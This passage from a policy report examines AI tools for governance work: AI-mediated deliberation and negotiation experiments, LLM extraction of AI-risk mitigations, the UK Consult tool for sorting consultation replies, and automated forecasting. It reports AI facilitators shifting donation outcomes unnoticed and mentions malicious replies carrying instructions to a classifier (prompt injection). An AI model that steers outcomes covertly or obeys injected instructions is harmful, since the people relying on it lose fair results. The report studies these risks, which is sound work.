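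The developer can also make many copies of the new model, as Brundage acknowledges, so the inspectors' numerical advantage is greatest before release. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so if the older model doesn't recognise a certain kind of deception, all five million reviews may miss it. Extra reviews are most useful where a problem is hard to find but easy to confirm, as with a software vulnerability, and much less useful for judging whether a policy is wise.

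Brundage applies the argument to negotiation too. Two companies or countries whose talks have stalled could give confidential information to a "mediator AI", which would suggest the best compromise by criteria they had agreed on. Each side would first use its own AI systems to check the mediator, and would need to be extremely sure that it worked as claimed and leaked nothing.

### AI mediation as a test case

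AI mediation has more experimental evidence than any other coordination tool, but its ambitious versions have not been tested between states. Vaintrob describes one in which every party has an AI delegate with information about the party's preferences and what it is willing to reveal. Human negotiators can get through only a few rounds of formal proposals, and often limit the number of parties to keep the talks manageable. The delegates could consider a huge number of proposals and bring back the promising ones for people to accept or reject.

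The experiments began with something more modest. In October 2024 Google DeepMind researchers reported on the Habermas Machine, a system for finding common ground, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Several of them describe its workings in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026):

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
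2. One language model drafts a set of statements (32, for example) that might express the group's shared view.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, using that person's written opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots, using a ranked-choice voting rule, and returns one or more of the top drafts.
5. Members rank what they receive and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised set.

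The researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to the groups' approval. A chatbot asked to "write a compromise" does not run a simulated election.

Overall, the study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, though *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who did so at just over 56%. They also rated the system's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups ended up less divided than they began. The system took seconds to do what took people minutes. At first it weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but Tessler and colleagues report that it tended to give minorities too much weight after processing the criticisms.

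The same 2026 review relays an objection from Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people reasoning freely together, and that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal of deliberation. This is a serious problem for public consultation, where an official may need to know how people disagree. It matters less for a treaty, since the parties are there to agree. But treaty negotiators have something at stake, while endorsing a statement about the voting age commits nobody to anything, so success with such statements may not carry over to treaties.

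*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes two later experiments that added stakes and had less favorable results. Groups of three divided real donations, totaling $7,200, among charities. Each group discussed its choices for five minutes at a time, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the final payout. The larger experiment, with 675 people, compared two styles of AI facilitation with none. Neither experiment found a significant improvement in agreement, yet participants preferred having the AI there. The most common reason they gave was that it made the discussion more inclusive, although the transcripts did not show more equal participation.

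The facilitators also moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, though Parisi and colleagues treat that analysis as exploratory, so the exact figure calls for some caution. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI was influencing the result. A mediation benchmark based on user satisfaction would therefore have given these facilitators a high score. A foundation funding a mediation benchmark would do better to measure whether agreement improved and whether the mediator pushed the outcome in some direction.

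The second experiment is closer to Brundage's proposal, because the mediator could see both sides' priorities. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, asked 164 people to play a seller arguing with a buyer over a basketball jersey, a refund and two hostile reviews. An AI always played the buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a novice human mediator, and the rest had no mediator.

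| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.53$). The AI did suggest trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, against 7% for the novices, and sellers' messages became less negative after it intervened. AI mediation also seemed to produce better deals than human mediation when the two sides cared about different things and so had more to gain from a trade, though the difference in their combined score narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.056$).

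Hale and Gratch caution that the results may not carry over to disputes between two people, or to comparisons with trained mediators. Sellers in the experiment also had a reason to state their priorities honestly, because they earned more by getting what they had said they wanted. In diplomacy, a government has reasons to exaggerate what it needs, and inaccurate priorities would make the mediator's suggestions worse.

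So AI mediation is feasible for drafting compromises and spotting trades, but these experiments don't show that it gets people to a deal they would otherwise have missed. The mediator also isn't always the bottleneck. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants in AI-mediated deliberation must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention limits how far it can grow. Its platform therefore lets AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, which saves attention but gives up some of the control that mediation was meant to preserve.

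### Objections to building these tools

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that companies may take the best opportunities first, so a charitable investor may merely displace a commercial one. But they argue that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that funders can choose applications with weak commercial demand. These include public goods and tools for users who don't spend much on technology, such as the government officials and policymakers Vaintrob mentions.

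As evidence that many opportunities remain open, she observed in 2025 that 80 or 90% of the latest companies at Y Combinator, a start-up programme, were working on AI. That supports her claim that the field was growing fast, but it also means many founders were looking for something to build. The reply is much more convincing for particular neglected tools than for AI applications in general. For example, companies will pay for software that helps them negotiate a merger, but they are less likely to pay for a version that two rival governments can both inspect and trust.

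A second worry is that building useful applications speeds up AI as a whole, leaving less time to prepare. For a negotiation tool the effect should be tiny and could go either way, because the tool might attract investment to AI but might also draw talented people away from making models more capable. Automated research is harder to defend, since methods developed for one field can also work in others. In such cases Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against what the world could have done with the extra time. That is the right comparison, but people who disagree about how useful extra time would be will also disagree about the answer. Most tools for governance research seem relatively safe to speed up, but a general benchmark for long, open-ended research projects would not be, even if it was meant to improve policy work.

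The hardest objection to answer is that coordination isn't always good. Companies that want to fix prices often fail because they can't agree on terms or trust one another to stick to them, and a tool that solves those problems for governments could solve them for a cartel. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt themselves warn that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. They also warn that tools that make commitments binding could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or could lock in choices before people understand them well enough.

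They flag these dangers but don't claim to have removed them. One partial answer is to select carefully among the applications in the group. A tool for verifying that a data centre complies with a public treaty is harder to misuse than one that lets any set of parties bind themselves in secret. Even an open mediation tool needs monitoring, because a company that supplied the mediator for many negotiations could tilt all of them slightly, and the charity experiment suggests that the participants might not notice.

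### How many people should work on this

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that perhaps 30% of people in the existential-risk field should already be focusing on this work, and that the share could easily pass half once the applications are a big deal. The 30% figure is a judgment, not a calculation. They give three main reasons. AI will do a growing part of the world's thinking, so directing it well could achieve more than direct technical work. The area has also been explored too little for its importance. And people can build different tools side by side, whereas policy advocates often compete for a few influential positions.

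One public commenter agreed that the area was neglected but put the right share closer to 5%. The commenter argued that companies will mostly build better forecasting and negotiating tools anyway, because politicians, business leaders and academics already want them. That leaves the field to automate research on AI safety, governance and strategy, where commercial incentives are weaker and its people have the necessary expertise. A co-author replied that getting a tool a few months sooner is still worth something, even if a market for it would eventually emerge. The co-author added that the commenter's reasoning would also count against automating safety research, because whichever company leads the AI race has an obvious interest in making its systems safe.

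Both may be right about different tools. People could settle part of the disagreement by checking which applications on the 2025 list companies now sell, and whether the people who most need them, such as treaty negotiators and regulators, can use them. If a high proportion are both on sale and usable by those people, that would favour the 5% figure, at least for the epistemic and coordination groups of applications.

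## Extracting and sorting documents: the MIT mitigation taxonomy and the UK's Consult tool

Extracting accident records was the step in the standards project that passed all three of Forethought's tests. It is one of many tasks that involve going through a lot of documents, pulling out the parts that matter and sorting them. Researchers at MIT have tried using language models to do this with reports about AI risk. The UK government does it with Consult, a tool that sorts the public's replies to consultations. The consultations described below concern cosmetic procedures, water and disability benefits, but a ministry planning an AI bill would have the same task.

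### Building the MIT taxonomy

Organisations that want to reduce AI risk can choose from many published frameworks, each with its own jargon and gaps. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) describes an attempt to collect their recommendations in one database. The team chose 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, including a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California bill. It extracted 831 mitigations from them, meaning actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. The team divided the work between people and language models roughly as follows.

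| Step | What people did | What language models did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing documents | Searched for and screened them | Nothing reported |
| Extracting mitigations | Extracted from the first four documents by hand, and later checked every entry against its source | Drafted lists of mitigations from attached documents |
| Designing categories | Grouped the first mitigations, then revised the groups over three rounds | Suggested names and descriptions |
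| Assigning categories | Reviewed every proposal and changed some | Proposed a category for each mitigation, with a confidence score and a reason |

In each round of revision, the team looked for mitigations that didn't fit any category, changed the categories, and tested the new version on one more document. It also tried quite different schemes, such as grouping mitigations by who carries them out or by the risk they address. The final draft has four broad categories and 23 subcategories, which cover all but 16 of the 831 mitigations.

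The team had planned to rely heavily on language models, but found partway through that the models missed some mitigations, merged several into one, and occasionally invented mitigations that the documents did not contain, similar to the fabricated references in South Africa's draft AI policy. The researchers then checked every extraction against the documents, which made the database more trustworthy but used up much of the time that the models were supposed to save.

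### Precision and recall

Two standard measures separate these errors. Recall is the share of relevant items that a tool finds, and precision is the share of items it returns that are relevant:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant items returned}}{\text{all relevant items}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant items returned}}{\text{all items returned}}$$

Missed mitigations lower recall, and invented ones lower precision.

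Suppose a researcher has 1,000 passages from AI laws, 50 of which require companies to report accidents. A tool with 90% recall finds 45 of the 50. If its precision is 60%, those 45 make up 60% of what it returns, so it returns 75 passages. Thirty of those are false alarms, and five relevant passages remain among the 925 it rejected.

The tool has made 35 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so its accuracy is 96.5%. A tool that returned nothing would be 95% accurate, so high accuracy can be misleading. Evaluations therefore often report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.72 here.

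False alarms are easy to fix because the researcher will notice them while reading the 75 passages. Misses are much harder to find. If the researcher reads a random 100 of the rejected passages, there is a 56% chance that none of the five misses will be among them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the researcher would have to read 417.

Whether five misses are acceptable depends on what the researcher wants to know. Forty-five examples should be enough to show what kinds of accident these laws usually cover, so reading 75 passages instead of 1,000 is well worth the five misses. But if the researcher wants to know whether any law requires companies to report near misses, the only one that does could be among the missing five. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* considers sorting goods for US export controls, a task in which no errors are acceptable.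 A person must therefore review the output unless the model never makes mistakes.

It also matters which items the tool misses. In the standards project, missing five accident reports at random would hardly change the estimate. But if all five were badly scanned reports from before the standard took effect, the earlier period would look safer than it was, and the standard would look less effective.

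### A test on AI laws

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify documents in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, regulations and standards hosted by CSET. According to CSET, they first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. They then classified more than 950 documents by the risks covered, the industries targeted and other features. By April 2026 the project had classified over 1,000 documents.

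Six documents is a very small test for a collection of that size. If a risk appears in one document in twenty, a random sample of six will miss it about 74% of the time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists AI welfare, risks from many AI systems interacting, and the centralisation of power among the topics that the fewest AGORA documents cover. That list could reflect real gaps in the law or a model that often overlooks those topics. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping the AI governance landscape* (2026) calls the patterns indicative and says they need further validation. Before a think tank tells a legislature that nobody has regulated a risk, it should read a good number of the documents that the model marked as not covering it.

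### How Consult works

Consult comes from the Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the UK government. The government runs around 600 consultations a year, and a few attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample of replies, agree on a list of themes, and then go through the full set marking which themes each reply mentions. Consult keeps this structure:

1. It goes through every answer to a question and groups similar ones to produce a list of themes.
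2. Officials review the list. They can merge, split, add or rename themes.
3. A language model assigns each answer to one or more of the agreed themes.
4. Officials check and correct the assignments. A dashboard then shows how often each theme occurs and lets them read the original answers.

In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested Consult on a live consultation for the first time, using responses about Scottish rules for non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Independent Water Commission then used it in a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) later reported a much larger test on a consultation about disability benefits, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 reviews of answers to individual questions.

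| | Cosmetic procedures | Water | Disability benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, Consult against reviewers | 0.76 | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.816 |
| F1, reviewers against each other | Not measured | 0.74 | 0.710 |
| Answers that reviewers left unchanged | 60% | Not reported | 73% |
| Median time to check an answer | 23 seconds | Not reported | 19 seconds |

The water figures come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. There are two scores because there were two groups of experts. The article also reports that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison is unfair to the humans, because Consult's answer could match either of two groups, while each group's could match only the other's.

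### Does Consult really match people?

The developers conclude from the disability benefits test that Consult's results matched the reviewers' results more closely than the reviewers' results matched each other. However, each reviewer started from Consult's themes for an answer and changed them if they seemed wrong.

This favours Consult even if every reviewer is diligent, because whoever writes the first draft tends to match the reviewers more often than they match each other. Suppose two reviewers each independently change Consult's themes for 27% of answers. Each then matches Consult on 73% of answers, but both leave Consult's themes alone on only 53%, so they will match each other much less often than they match Consult. The two scores also come from different phases of the test, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between, so the reviewers may have agreed with each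 other less partly because they had a worse list.

Consult's scores on replies from a campaign website differed greatly between phases. When two reviewers checked each reply, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against them, slightly below the 0.48 the reviewers scored against each other. In the next phase, one reviewer checked each reply, and Consult scored about 0.86. The Incubator for AI finds this encouraging, but such a large increase suggests the two phases did not measure the same thing.

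Better evidence comes from a similar tool at another ministry, the Department for Transport. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a blind test, in which people sorted about 9,100 answers without seeing the tool's output. The tool scored 0.75, with 90% recall and 71% precision. In live use, where reviewers started from its output, it scored 0.93. The two scores come from different sets of answers, so seeing the output first may explain only part of the gap.

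The department also measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance matches. Over eight questions, plus samples of 50 answers from two more, kappa was 0.52 between people, most of them trained crowd workers, and 0.56 between the tool and those people. On the one blind question where two of the department's own researchers had coded the same answers, kappa was 0.77 between the researchers and 0.60 between the tool and the researchers, though this was on just 50 answers. These tools therefore probably assign answers to an agreed list of themes about as well as a typical human coder and somewhat worse than a careful pair of specialists.

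Finding the themes is harder. Without human help, the transport tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found (75% recall), and only half of the themes it proposed matched one of theirs. Some of the others may have been real themes that people missed, and some may have been made up, but the test did not distinguish between them. The department concluded that officials should spend their time reviewing the list of themes, and made a formal check of the assignments optional.

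### What it costs

In the water review, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, or roughly half a penny each. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government estimates that analysing consultations by hand takes 75,000 days of work a year and costs £20 million, or about £267 a day. At that rate, and assuming a 7.4-hour working day, the checking cost around £800, over three times as much as the AI.

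Twenty-two hours is also far too short to check every response. At 19 seconds each, checking 50,000 responses would take 264 hours and cost about £9,500, while 22 hours would be enough for about 4,000. The savings therefore depend on officials being willing to leave most of the assignments unchecked. The Scottish reviewers, who did check everything, told Makinson and colleagues that they would rather not, but would first need more confidence in the results.

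*Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives an early government estimate that the analysis is 400 times cheaper than existing methods. The saving on a whole consultation is much smaller, because people still design the questions, review the themes and write the report. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50 to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

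The UK government has a £20 million bill to reduce, which gives it reason to build Consult itself, and it has published the code. No customer for a database of AI laws or mitigations has a comparable bill, so a funder concerned with AI risk could probably speed up such a database more than Consult.

### Checking by sample

Sorting documents suits early automation because there are many similar items and a person can judge each one quickly. An official could check 400 randomly chosen answers, at 19 seconds each, in about two hours and estimate the share of assignments that need changing to within about 4 percentage points. The sample needs to be hardly any larger for 50,000 answers than for 5,000, so checking takes a smaller share of the total work as the job grows. The choice of comparison in the standards project can't be checked by sampling because it is a single decision.

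The sample also has to come from the answers that the tool will process. The disability benefits team had to generate and test themes before the consultation closed, so late replies might have raised new subjects. After the deadline, the team checked another 200 answers to each of the 17 questions. Consult scored 0.849, slightly better than before.

A model's probabilities may not show which of its classifications are doubtful. The Department for Transport hoped to use them as a warning, but its model gave almost every classification a probability close to 100%, including those that reviewers thought were wrong. Checking a random sample is less efficient than checking only the doubtful cases, but it doesn't rely on the model to flag its own mistakes.

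### Rare replies, loaded categories and invented respondents

Sampling estimates common errors well but often misses rare ones. The department's calculator gives the number of replies officials need to read to be about 95% confident of seeing every main theme. For 5,000 replies and 15 themes, each appearing in at least 5% of replies, it gives 120. But if only five of the 5,000 replies came from engineers who had noticed the same dangerous flaw in a proposed rule, a sample of 120 would have about an 11% chance of including any of them.

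The transport tool searches separately for rare points that matter to policy, which is sensible, but the department evaluated this feature only with reviewers who had seen the tool's suggestions. The water team also read stakeholders' responses in detail by hand. This guards against missing an unusual point from a known organisation, but not one from an unknown engineer.

Consult had particular trouble with views that no theme covered. In the Scottish test, it could label an answer "Other" if the reason given was not on the list. It used the label 47 times, and reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes, and reviewers later thought that a longer list Consult had produced at the start covered most of the answers they had labelled "Other". But in about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", because Consult had recorded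 people who gave an unexpected reason as having given none.

Choosing themes also means deciding what matters. The Scottish officials split a single theme about all legally protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into one theme for each, because they knew which decisions the analysis had to inform. A model given only the replies doesn't have this information. Small differences in sorting can also change which theme officials report as the most common. For one Scottish question, the reviewers' corrections reduced Consult's top theme from 318 mentions to 250 and raised its second from 277 to 329. The evaluation treats differences of this size as minor, which is reasonable if officials want the top three themes, but not if the minister's statement will name the most common concern.

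The MIT taxonomy has the same difficulty. Its "risk management" category holds 125 mitigations, ranging from a formal method of safety analysis to checks on suppliers, and the team now thinks it should be split. "Model alignment" holds only nine. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds this striking, given how important alignment is for catastrophic risks, but warns that the counts depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries. Even with perfect precision and recall, those boundaries could be in the wrong place.

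Finally, counting themes only makes sense if a person is behind each reply. Campaigns already make counts hard to interpret, but their replies often share wording that officials can recognise. Someone with a language model can now produce thousands of differently worded replies, each with its own plausible story. In the Scottish example, the third most common theme had 142 mentions after correction, so 200 invented replies mentioning it would have moved it into first place. Checking a sample wouldn't reveal the problem, because a reviewer who read an invented reply would only confirm that Consult had put it under the right theme.

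Officials could verify respondents' identities, though this would deter some real people. They could also rely less on the counts. People choose whether to reply to a consultation, so the totals don't measure public opinion even when every reply is genuine, and the transport department's guidance already recommends "a dominant view was" over an exact percentage. Flooding is less effective if officials treat replies as a source of arguments, but this can't replace real participation where a decision's legitimacy partly depends on it. A malicious reply might also contain instructions to the model, such as an order to record every other reply as supportive. The department is testing its tool against such attacks.

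## Forecasting AI developments with AI systems

Most forecasting questions eventually get a yes-or-no answer, unlike the choice of themes for a consultation. Developers can therefore measure whether an automated forecaster, a language model that searches for evidence and returns a probability, is improving.

### How an automated forecaster works

Suppose a think tank wants to know in October whether a legislature will pass a bill that makes AI companies report accidents. A typical system goes through roughly these steps:

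1. It rewrites the question so that anyone could settle it later, for example "Will both chambers pass the bill by 31 December?" Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) suggests trying several versions, since one wording may miss what the user wanted to know.
2. It searches for evidence. The agents that Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested usually read 5 to 20 pages in full and took five or six minutes.
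3. It looks for a base rate, such as how often similar bills at the same stage passed within three months.
4. It adjusts the base rate for this particular bill. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, tells its own bots to write down the time left, what happens if nothing changes, and a scenario for each outcome. The bots must then give extra weight to the status quo.
5. It repeats the exercise, often with models from different companies, and takes the mean or median.
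6. It corrects for past errors. If only 80% of its earlier 90% forecasts came true, it pulls new ones down.

Designs differ in the details. The system in Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, keeps a running probability and a short summary of the evidence, and updates both at each step instead of piling up documents. Base rates seem to help. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, 40% of the top 15 prize-winning bots in one season calculated them rigorously, against 7% of the bottom half of winners. (Developers who bother with base rates may well be more careful about everything else.)

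### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster says 80%, the event happens about 80% of the time.

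Suppose a forecaster considers ten possible events and rates five as likely and five as unlikely. Four of the likely events happen, and so does one of the unlikely ones.

| Forecaster | Likely events | Unlikely events | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 5% | No | 0.18 |
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |

A forecaster who always predicts the base rate can be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling which events are more likely. Similarly, in tests by Liptay and colleagues, the best-calibrated of four agents was also the least accurate.

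*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested agents built on eight leading models on 287 questions. On about a quarter of them, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. Even a good forecaster would do so fairly often, as the careful forecaster does on two of the ten questions, so this result alone doesn't show that the agents forecast badly.

### Comparisons with top human forecasters

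Metaculus regularly compares bots' forecasts with those of its Pros, a group of forecasters with excellent records. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' answers. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, combined each team's forecasts, and scored the bot team against the Pro team. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for all six seasons.

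| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The improvement between 2025 and 2026 is too large to be luck, but the last two seasons don't show whether bots or Pros are better. The 95% confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer. Pros also use language models, so the contest compares AI working alone with skilled people working with AI.

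ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of its questions come from data series such as economic statistics, and others from prediction markets and similar platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Its overall $p$-value was 0.41, which means there was no statistically significant difference between it and the superforecasters, but this does not show that they are equal.

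The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those to today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

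The market questions have a separate problem, because forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, including the superforecasters, reliably beat that price. A system could therefore do well on these questions largely by copying the crowd's forecast. A ministry trying to forecast whether a rival government will license a particular AI model will often have no such forecast available.

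In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants forecast events over about four months, including whether a US state or EU country would restrict data-centre development, and those closest to the right answer for longest earned the most points. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours on the winning bot, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

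A Cup has only about fifty questions, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) points out that almost any two competent systems are statistically tied at a few dozen questions, so the win is weak evidence that Liang's bot is the best. Three AIs finished in the top five, which is better evidence that AI forecasters as a group now compete with good human ones, though the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best.

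Price and speed may matter more to a policy team than a small difference in accuracy between AI and human forecasters. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while FutureSearch, a forecasting company, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A think tank that could once afford a single professional forecast can now get forecasts on a hundred questions and update them every month.

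### Writing and settling questions automatically

Making hundreds of forecasts requires hundreds of well-written questions, and someone has to look up each outcome. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) describes how FutureSearch automated both tasks. Agents used 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, to propose 14,073 rough questions, then added exact criteria for resolving each one. Other agents rejected questions that were ambiguous or trivial, or whose answers would be hard to look up. After the team removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

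In January 2026, three agents looked up the answer to each question, and a fourth examined the cases where they disagreed. A human expert checked 100 of the results and found four mistakes. Three of the 100 questions should have been annulled, and the researchers used this to estimate an overall annulment rate of about 4%, compared with roughly 8% for Metaculus's human-written questions. The expert needed 13 minutes per question, so settling all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

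The agents had most trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. Few newspapers would cover a government tender for an undersea cable, for instance, so finding no report of one is only weak evidence that it wasn't published. Many AI governance questions present the same difficulty, such as whether a regulator has quietly opened an investigation.

Only 29% of the events happened. Someone who knew that rate and forecast it every time would have scored about 0.21, while the best system in the main comparison scored 0.134. The models' forecasts were too high, averaging between 37% and 42%. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no, which is probably worth remembering when forecasting AI legislation.

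### Where good forecasting agents fail

FutureSearch used 1,417 of these questions to study how agents reason. Liptay and colleagues gave every agent the same frozen collection of web pages. The best single agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.131 (lower is better), ahead of agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.143) and GPT-5.4 (0.151). On a slightly smaller set of questions, FutureSearch's system scored 0.119 and the Opus agent scored 0.130.

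Human experts then examined 130 questions on which the Opus agent had done badly, either outright or compared with FutureSearch's system. They found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. On most of the others, the agent's forecast was good but events turned out otherwise.

One question was whether a Nigerian lecturers' union would begin a new national strike lasting at least a week. The agent gave 72%, relying heavily on the union president's statement that the next strike would be total, with "no going back". He had also said the union would meet again before deciding. FutureSearch's system gave 30%, and the strike did not happen.

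The second case was a long-delayed Brazilian bill on recycling and reuse. The agent gave it a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of the year, because the house had repeatedly scheduled votes on it and not held them. But Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, so its government had a strong reason to want an achievement to present there. In one run, the agent made 17 searches about the bill and none about the summit. FutureSearch's system gave the bill a 70% chance, and the house approved it 12 days before the summit opened.

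These mistakes are worrying for AI governance because they could affect so many of its questions. Base rates help forecast whether a company will hold back a model as it promised, or whether a government will rush out a rule before it hosts an AI summit, but the forecaster also has to work out what the people involved want.

### Forecasts about AI itself

Few published results cover questions about AI specifically. Metaculus includes some of these questions in its tournaments, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March 2026, but its spring analysis compares scores by question format, not by subject.

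The limited evidence looks discouraging. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. Its examples include a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. It offers two explanations. The misses may amount to one big error, since AI capabilities tend to advance together, in which case forecasters could do better in future. Alternatively, the standard method of starting from a base rate and adjusting a little may work badly for AI. If so, telling a bot to favour the status quo makes its AI forecasts worse.

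Asking an AI forecaster to assume fast progress apparently doesn't fix this. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that it then just raises its numbers on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. Subject knowledge may not be enough either. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts from a 2022 tournament on AI, climate, nuclear and pandemic risks. Superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

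For now, it seems reasonable to rely on automated forecasters more for whether an AI bill will pass than for what AI will be able to do when the bill takes effect. The gap is also a good target for funders. Hedge funds already pay for accurate general forecasting, as The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports, but they have little reason to pay for a thousand questions about safety rules and laboratory practices. FutureSearch's pipeline could generate those questions cheaply.

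### Distant, unprecedented and conditional questions

Almost all of this evidence concerns events a few months away. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. Even a slightly longer horizon can affect performance. When FutureSearch ran the same Claude model in two sets of agent software, the two setups tied on questions 30 days ahead. At 60 days, one still scored about 0.145, while the other's score worsened to 0.154.

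Automated forecasters will readily answer questions about events as far off as 2040. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by then, and five minutes later it gave a probability of 7%. It described this as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", which sets aside the development that AI policy has to plan for. Nobody can score the answer for years, and by then the system will be obsolete. Forethought notes that base rates help least on some of the most important questions, and that current models often fail to detect when a question is unlike those they have handled before.

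Policymakers also need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen if the legislature passed a particular law. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. The experts it spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

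A correct conditional forecast can still mislead readers about whether a policy works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI systems turn out to be dangerous this year. If they do, the legislature passes a safety law with 60% probability, and otherwise with 10%. Without the law, the chance of a serious accident next year is 40% if the systems are dangerous and 10% if they aren't. The law cuts either figure by a quarter. The correct forecast is then a 24% chance of an accident if the law passes and 15% if it doesn't. The law reduces the risk, but it looks harmful because legislators are more likely to pass it when the systems are dangerous.

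The legislature wants a causal forecast, which holds the danger fixed and changes only the law. An AI forecaster could approximate one by working through many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine with enough computing power. Testing the forecast is much harder, since nobody can observe the same country with and without the law. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying out such tests in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Success there would be encouraging but might not carry over to real countries, where legislatures can change rules that are fixed in a game.

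### Leaked answers

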